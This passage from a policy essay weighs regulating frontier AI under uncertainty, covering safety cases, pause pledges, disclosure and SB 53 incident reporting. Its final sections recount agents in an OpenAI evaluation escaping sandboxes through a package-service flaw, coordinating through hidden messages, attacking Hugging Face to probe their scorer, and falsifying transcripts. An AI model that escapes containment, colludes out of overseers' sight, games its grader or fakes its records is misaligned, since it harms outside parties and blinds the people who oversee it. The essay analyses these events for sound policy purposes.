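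Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines do not cover a model's release or its use inside the company.

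The proposed procedure is fairly demanding. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent, and the training team must respond to it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the discovery of a weakness that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

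A law could require most of these steps now, since an inspector can easily check whether a company wrote a dissent and answered it. Setting a standard for how good the argument must be is harder, and the guidelines leave that to OpenAI's executives. thezvi called the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubted that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that they rely on listing risks, presumably because a list omits any risks its writers have not thought of.

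No developer appears to have published a full safety case for a frontier model and had independent experts judge it. Anthropic came closest in October 2025 with a pilot report that covered only one kind of danger, the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or oversight. METR, an outside group, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, though it disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

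In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders may therefore soon learn what independent experts concluded without seeing all the evidence. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that an earlier pilot review found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and that the reviewers had not verified the company's fixes.

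### Promises to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It instead provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, and has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

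In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation he considered oversimplified but not wrong.

An opponent of binding duties could fairly point out that even a company known for its safety commitments did not want to remain bound by this one. But Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge does not show whether it could have built adequate safeguards but feared falling behind while it did so, or whether nobody knew how to build them. A law that applied equally to its rivals would have made the pledge easier to keep in the first case, but would have stopped everyone in the second.

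Companies also disagree about when they need to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both could have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but outsiders had no common standard to check them against.

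OpenAI later proposed shared standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wanted to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. The proposal also left open how anyone would enforce the levels. Still, one of the largest developers was now recommending a requirement close to the one in SB 1047 that industry groups had called infeasible.

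### A duty to use the best available safeguards

A law can require a developer to make its model safe to a set level, or to use the best safeguards available. OpenAI takes the first approach in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI can apply that standard because its own leadership decides what is sufficient. A court would need another way to decide, and existing measurements do not provide one.

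A duty to use the best available safeguards requires only a comparison. Suppose two filters cost about the same and block equally few harmless requests, but one lets through 2 percent of a large and varied set of attacks and the other 10 percent. Neither figure predicts how many real attackers would succeed, but a developer that chose the worse filter would have little excuse. The ranking could be wrong for untested attacks, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison, but it would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

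American water law made a similar change in 1972. Earlier rules had depended on how clean the river was, and regulators struggled to prove which polluter had made it too dirty. The Clean Water Act added limits based on what the best available and affordable technology could achieve, which regulators could enforce without tracing the harm to a particular factory. Their job was easier than an AI regulator's would be, because they could measure what came out of a pipe and the technology changed slowly.

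Such a duty would also reduce the danger Chilson raises, that a law would freeze current practice, because developers would have to adopt better safeguards as they appeared. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can develop their safeguards incrementally along with their models. But a company cannot adopt a method that a rival keeps secret, and a court cannot easily tell which safeguards were available if nobody publishes results.

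The more serious weakness is that the best available safeguards may not be good enough. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe and every known filter were easy to defeat, a developer could install the best filter, release the model and claim to have met its duty. A legislature could prevent this by counting restricted access and delayed release as available safeguards. Both work without any advance in alignment or filtering, and OpenAI has used both. A developer that relied on a weak filter would then have to argue that restricting or delaying release was too great a burden for the danger it would have averted, which would be hard if the developer's own tests had shown both a dangerous capability and a failing filter.

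## Whether weak evidence is a reason to wait

Tests can reveal some dangerous capabilities but cannot show that a model has none, and developers cannot yet show that their safeguards are good enough. Someone who accepts all of this may still disagree with Lofgren that the legislature should have put SB 1047 aside, because her conclusion also depends on whether a premature law would do more harm than might occur while the state waits for better evidence.

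### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* to help governments weigh acting early against waiting for better evidence, a choice they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the danger. AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects, so the evidence tends to describe models that developers have already replaced.

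Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting a dilemma, but they make no policy recommendations. Legislating too early and waiting too long may not be equally bad. A legislature can repeal a bad law, even if companies that have built their procedures around it may resist, while nobody can reverse a pandemic. But a bad law is certain to do harm, and the catastrophe may never happen.

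David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows its effects, and by the time people know them it has become hard to change. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they could easily correct. On that advice, a legislature unsure about frontier models should pass rules it can revise rather than pass none.

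### The case for waiting

American headlamp rules show how a law can lock in a poor practice. The sealed-beam headlamp, whose bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit, was an improvement when American states standardised it around 1940. Federal rules later kept the requirement and, until 1983, barred the replaceable-bulb lamps that European drivers already used. But this danger comes from rules that prescribe a method, and SB 1047 contained few of those.

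Haste makes such mistakes more likely. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, counted 120 federal proposals on AI in a year and 600 more in the states. Brice (2024) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that she considered them rushed, ad hoc measures that often ignored unforeseen consequences.

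In a passage of their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way weather forecasters can check theirs, against thousands of days of results.

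Forecasters' disagreements suggest that the difficulty is real. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

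This is a good reason not to base a statute on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. It is a weaker reason to oppose duties concerning narrower harms, such as a cyberattack costing $500 million, because testers can examine at least some of the steps involved. It also doesn't show that waiting is safe, because someone who rejects all the estimates cannot rely on a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, in a July 2024 essay, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. If so, the burden should be heavier for rules that restrict more. A ban on releasing a model would need far more support than a duty to publish how the developer tested it.

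### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and a prominent opponent of SB 1047, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Until then, the laws that already cover computer systems would cover AI too. His firm includes the idea in its proposals for federal legislation. According to a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, any new law should clearly define the marginal risks and target harms directly.

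Casado's evidence is that past warnings about AI proved exaggerated. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in 2019, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years, with minimal effects on security threats in his view. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example of this. He cites internet worms as a risk new enough to justify new policy.

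Casado uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than the researchers whose support he claims. In *A Path*, Bommasani and colleagues meant any additional risk that AI creates compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Casado means a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". If a model made an existing crime ten times easier, Bommasani and colleagues would consider that a large marginal risk, but Casado might not consider it a marginal risk at all.

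Comparing AI with what people could do anyway is sensible, and SB 1047 did something similar by excluding harms that a search engine or a weaker model could have enabled just as well. But the comparison is hard to make. Hong and colleagues' biology trial measured marginal risk directly, and its result was still compatible with AI being either a large help or a large handicap. A legislature that waited to understand the marginal risk might have to wait for several more such trials.

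The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the model before it. Each release appears to add little risk compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the chance of success is 2.6 times what it was (1.1 to the tenth power). A regulator can see the full increase only by keeping the baseline fixed, for instance at what people could do without AI.

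GPT-2 is an odd example of wasted caution, because the delay did little harm and produced evidence. OpenAI released the model in stages over almost nine months, looked for misuse, reported no strong evidence of any and then published the full version. Even if one generation of models is harmless, the next may not be. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### Why the evidence may not arrive by itself

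Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive in the meantime. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues doubt that it will, because companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

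A company may even prefer not to write down what it knows. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that opposing lawyers can use engineers' emails to persuade a jury. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as one that a company lost after discussing a risk internally. Russell and colleagues expected liability to encourage AI safety research. It may do that and still discourage developers from recording the results, unless the law also requires them to keep records.

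The evidence that researchers do publish is skewed towards what is easiest to measure. They can readily test whether a language model makes openly harmful statements about a group of people, but its subtler associations are harder to detect and tend to remain after training has removed the open statements. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mainly reflected a model's general capability. A policymaker who counted studies would therefore learn more about what researchers can measure than about where the dangers are.

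Casper and colleagues also warn against trusting a clean record when a disaster would have no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records. But Challenger fits their argument imperfectly, because engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and advised against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. The damaged seals were recorded near misses, so the case supports collecting and heeding such records more than acting without evidence.

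Because of these gaps, Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules. They list fifteen, from registering models to reporting incidents, and a government could adopt any of them without assuming that a particular risk is real. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, they found that the United States had fully put in place only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI.

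They call the downside of requiring registration practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for assessments by outside experts, who need time and access. Another item on the list would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. SB 1047 included a similar comparison to help courts judge reasonable care, so courts applying this "process" rule would come close to judging whether the developer was careful enough.

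Opponents may fear that process rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. They are right as long as the information is sound. If a weak test finds no problem, a lawmaker may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to regulate.

The most persuasive evidence would be a catastrophe. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out in its response to *A Path* that ideally nobody will ever have this evidence. The article recommended if-then commitments like those in developers' safety frameworks. It argued that the law should make companies adopt and keep such commitments, but that it was premature to fix particular triggers in a statute because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

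### Tobacco, saccharin and the question of motive

Casper and colleagues suspect that some calls for evidence are meant to delay regulation, as similar calls were in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. They print several statements without their sources and invite readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and a third is from the letter in which Lofgren and other representatives asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Casper and colleagues end by quoting the statement "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay" from S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company.

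The close resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965, epidemiologists had spent fifteen years publishing strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had accepted it the year before, so the doctor was asking for proof that already existed. In 2024, much of the evidence about frontier models did not exist, as supporters of SB 1047 largely accepted.

Concealment is the part of the tobacco story that applies best to AI, because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al.) draws this lesson from tobacco, where it says the suppression of independent research limited consumers' choices, undermined stronger state policies and led to expensive litigation.

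Industry is also sometimes right to ask for more research. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group, campaigned against the ban. Congress suspended it, ordered further study and required a warning label in the meantime. Scientists later found that the rats' tumours arose through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. The council was correct, even though it had an obvious financial motive. Congress had done roughly what Casper and colleagues recommend, delaying a substantive rule and adopting a process rule while the research continued.

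Casper and colleagues' most pointed charge is that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors, including Li and Stoica, had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and Probabl. An October 2024 update to *A Path* acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations and stated that the article gave only their personal views, but it did not name the companies. In 2025 the same group published a successor in *Science* and listed their outside roles, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale.

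According to Brice, Casado told a conference in December 2024, "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias." He added that he should be a voice in the debate but not drive it the way he had over SB 1047.

Readers need to know about such interests when they must take someone's word for something, such as whether a summary of the research is fair. Such interests matter much less when anyone can check the steps of an argument. Who owns part of Anyscale does not affect whether a test can show that a model is safe enough, and university researchers without a known stake also claimed that the tests are weak.

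The evidence on how industry influences AI rules is also less damning than the tobacco comparison implies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They did not study private lobbying or companies' influence over which research gets done. If industry distorts the evidence, it probably does so earlier, in choosing what to study and publish, which is where Casper and colleagues see most of the bias.

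### A worked example

Suppose that a substantive duty would cost society 10 units and, if the hazard is real, would prevent a loss of 100 units. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, imposing the duty now has an expected net benefit of 100p − 10 units, which is positive only if p exceeds 10 percent.

The legislature could instead start with a disclosure rule that costs 1 and has probability q of revealing in time whether the hazard is real. If the rule shows that the hazard is real, the legislature imposes the duty and gains 100 − 10 = 90. Otherwise it imposes nothing. The expected value of starting with disclosure is therefore 90pq − 1.

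If the chance that the hazard is real is 5 percent, imposing the duty now loses 5 on average (0.05 × 100 − 10). Starting with disclosure is worth 4.5q − 1, which is better than doing nothing if q exceeds about 0.22. If the chance is 20 percent, imposing the duty now gains 10 on average. Starting with disclosure is then worth 18q − 1, which is more than 10 only if q exceeds about 0.61.

| Chance that the hazard is real | Value of the duty now | Value of disclosure first | Disclosure first is best if q exceeds |
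|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9 | 0.9q − 1 | never |
| 5% | −5 | 4.5q − 1 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0 | 9q − 1 | 0.11 |
| 20% | +10 | 18q − 1 | 0.61 |
| 50% | +40 | 45q − 1 | 0.91 |

Disclosure is most useful when the probability of the hazard is around 10 percent, where the legislature can least tell whether the duty is worthwhile. If the hazard is very unlikely, even a cheap disclosure rule wastes money. The delay does too much harm when the hazard is likely, unless disclosure is almost sure to work.

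If q is 0.5, disclosure first is the best choice whenever p is between about 2 and 16 percent, so the legislature does not need an exact value of p. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of seven could support the same law, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

The figures are invented. The example assumes that the duty prevents the whole loss, that disclosure never gives a false answer, and that society cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that the legislature acts on what it learns, and does nothing if it doesn't learn the truth in time.

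Immature science matters most when it leaves doubt about whether safeguards work, and that doubt is an argument for learning more before imposing the duty. If the best available safeguards would avert only half the loss, the duty's value at a 20 percent chance falls from 10 to zero (0.2 × 50 − 10). Requiring disclosure first is then worth 0.2 × q × (50 − 10) − 1, or 8q − 1, which is positive if q exceeds 0.125.

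The assumption that the legislature does nothing without an answer matters just as much. Transformer's writer feared that passing a law after a dangerous capability appeared might take another 24 months, which would make q small. But suppose the original law states that the duty will begin on a fixed date unless disclosure has shown that the hazard isn't real, and that the duty would still work if it began then. At a 20 percent chance, disclosure first is now worth 18q + 10(1 − q) − 1, or 9 + 8q. It beats imposing the duty immediately if q exceeds 0.125, instead of 0.61, so most of the loss from waiting in this example comes from waiting without a deadline.

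### Car exhausts and the Clean Air Act of 1970

Lawmakers have sometimes imposed a duty before anyone had the technology to meet it. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent a year later. No mass-produced car could do this at the time. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the bill through the Senate, argued that Congress should decide what public health required and not be limited by what seemed feasible.

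The manufacturers said they could not meet the deadline. The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone it by a year for companies that had tried in good faith to meet it, but the agency at first refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to reconsider, partly because wrongly refusing a delay seemed likely to do more harm than wrongly granting one. The court in effect faced its own evidence dilemma. The EPA then granted the delay but set interim limits, and carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models. After Congress postponed the deadline further, new cars had to meet the original limit on hydrocarbons from 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide from 1981. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and the original figure became binding only in the 1990s.

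The law came before the technology, which arrived years late. Congress also avoided the mistake of the headlamp rules by setting a required result and letting manufacturers choose the device.

The comparison with AI fails because a law that requires a result works only if somebody can measure that result. An engineer can run a car on rollers through a fixed driving cycle, collect the exhaust and calculate the grams of each pollutant per mile. Congress and the carmakers could therefore tell whether emissions had fallen by 90 percent, but nobody could tell whether an AI developer had cut the risk of catastrophe by that much. The hazard from cars was also better understood, since scientists had traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s. And because smog does its damage gradually, Congress could risk extending a deadline, which it might not be able to do if the danger were a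 sudden disaster.

Even a good measurement can be gamed. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road before the scandal broke in 2015. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, but nobody has an instrument that measures their catastrophic risk in ordinary use.

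The Clean Air Act therefore answers the part of the argument against SB 1047 about missing safeguards better than the part about missing measurements. A legislature can demand a safeguard that does not yet exist, because the demand may lead someone to develop it. The lack of a measurement is a more serious obstacle, because the state cannot tell whether the developer has complied. A law could set a demanding target for something that testers can measure, such as how long experts need to get past a filter. Developers would then probably improve that figure, but the danger might not fall.

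### From demanding evidence to producing it

By 2025 the researchers who had called for a high standard of evidence were focusing on how to produce that evidence. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the successor to *A Path*, appeared in *Science* on 31 July. It had the same seventeen authors, plus three members of California's working group: Cuéllar, Chayes and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani, the lead author, said in an interview in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy could speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He also acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to block regulation in the past.

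The group asked governments to make the largest AI companies disclose more about how they reduce risks. They also wanted incentives for outside testing before release, with published results and a published account of how much time and access the testers had. Independent researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection. The group did not repeat the demand that "highly committal policy" meet a high evidentiary standard.

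The change was partly one of emphasis, since *A Path* had already favoured transparency, evaluation and the reporting of misuse. But Casper and colleagues had complained that *A Path* gave regulators no particular role in most of this. The *Science* paper cited their criticism and gave regulators such a role. A month earlier, in the California working group's report, Bommasani and colleagues had widened what should count as evidence to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience alongside observed harm. On that view, a legislature may act on evidence from a simulated cyberattack, whereas Lofgren had stressed the lack of evidence of actual harm.

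Casper and colleagues had also found the milestones in *A Path* too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. The *Science* paper does not solve this problem, because it leaves for future work the question of which findings should lead to which policies. A legislature therefore cannot learn from it how much evidence would justify a substantive rule.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that the field has no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy. He credits the *International AI Safety Report* with gathering the evidence but thinks that forming a consensus is a separate job. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take it on and to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses standard terms for likelihood and records disagreements that its authors cannot resolve.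 He concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money, and cites Casper and colleagues on the industry's interest in the outcome. He wrote before the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI, and considered that panel's function still unclear. Until a body does this work, a legislature that postpones a duty until scientists agree will have to judge for itself when they have agreed.

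## How disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower rules work without settled science

A legislature can require developers to publish their test results, report accidents and let employees warn the authorities before scientists agree on how dangerous frontier models are, because these rules draw on what people inside the companies already know. The rules still depend on some scientific judgment, which caused a problem for the incident rule in California's SB 53 in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, and the state concluded that the law did not require a report.

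### Disclosure

A disclosure rule requires a developer to state which tests it ran, what they showed and why it considered the model fit to release. The regulator does not have to know which test is best, because outside experts can look for mistakes in the account. They can also check whether the developer did what it had promised.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's published safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the complaint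 only because the framework was public, but settling it still required somebody to interpret the framework and measure the model's autonomy.

A developer can also mislead readers without writing anything false. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability half the time. A developer that runs it five times has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5^5) of getting at least one clean result, and could publish only that result. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could probably act against such a report if the office learned of the other runs. A developer that chose the tests on which its model looked safest would be harder to challenge.

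The distortion can be large. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles about antidepressants with the records of 74 trials held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the articles, 94 percent of the trials appeared to favour the drug, but the FDA had judged only 51 percent to be positive. The researchers could discover this because companies had registered their trials with the agency in advance and sent it the results. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to register tests before running them.

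Readers also need reports that they can compare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had made the criteria stricter and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. The scores predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they are a baseline for judging the law's effects.

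The index measures how much a company reveals, so a high score would not show that the company's tests were good. A developer could fully describe a weak test. Without an agreed test, disclosure works only if developers explain their methods in enough detail for readers to spot such weaknesses. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been useless without an explanation of how METR counted cheating in each.

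### Lessons from aircraft and medical devices

Incident reporting starts with events that have already happened, so nobody has to predict them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

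The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names and passes on the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. Aircraft operators must separately notify federal accident investigators of certain events, including in-flight fires and flight control failures, even if nobody was hurt. A mechanic can recognise a failed flight control without calculating how likely it was to cause a crash.

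Medical device manufacturers have a harder judgment to make, because they must report not just deaths and serious injuries but also malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Many reports have arrived late or not at all. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious problems were even less likely to reach it. Congress later required hospitals to report as well. But Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million recent reports from manufacturers and found that only about 71 percent had clearly met the 30-day deadline.

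Because of this, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports may increase because devices have become worse or because manufacturers have become more honest. A single detailed report can still reveal a flaw nobody had suspected, as a report of the United crew's experience could have done for TWA.

Lessons from incidents may become outdated sooner in AI than in aviation. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may fail differently. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an investigator has fewer similar events to compare. But developers use many of the same tools around their models, such as sandboxes and software for fetching packages, so a weakness in one company's tools may well exist at another.

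### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could see their full ability. The models ran in sandboxes whose only route to the internet was through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later attributed the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

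Researchers from two groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and had started looking for ways to cheat. The agents discovered they could leave one another messages through the package service. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

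The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their records. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent made it appear that it had run a different command, though only on a small scale.

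SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but no known harm near the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |
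| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | A loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In a legal commentary, LawAI likewise found that only the deception clause could apply, and considered it "far less clear" that the attack met every part of the clause.

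The falsified transcripts look like deception, even though OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and not the people or systems watching for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI was running the scorer, and a false transcript could mislead a safety monitor just as easily.

The law's exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. It probably did not apply to OpenAI's evaluation, because ExploitGym was designed to make models hack assigned targets, not to make them deceive OpenAI. KQED, however, states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

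The hardest question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company could therefore argue that the attack revealed a weakness in its test arrangements and little about the danger to the public. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model and using it internally. Hundreds of agents working together to break into a real company surely indicates some increase in the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, but nobody has an accepted method for calculating how much.

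OpenAI therefore had no clear duty to report the attack, although it could reasonably have done so under the deception clause. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services was more certain, telling legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings on the falsified transcripts sixteen days later, so the Office may have reached that view without the most relevant evidence.

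The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but those communications may not have included a formal report under SB 53. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use such a request to check.

### Deadlines, near misses and secrecy

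A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Small frontier developers have the same duties as large ones, but the law sets a penalty only for large ones.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and planned to use them in an attack, the theft would not qualify under the clause on weights until somebody had been hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* summarises the position on hacking as "no harm, no need to report". This limits what regulators can learn, just as aviation investigators would have little to study if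 airlines reported only accidents that injured people.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also favours a developer that is slow to investigate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. A rule that covered sandbox escapes could have alerted the state to one of those earlier events, if OpenAI had recognised it and complied.

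Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. Under that bill, a model's autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls could both count as safety incidents, even without an injury. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised the same doubt as under SB 53's deception clause.

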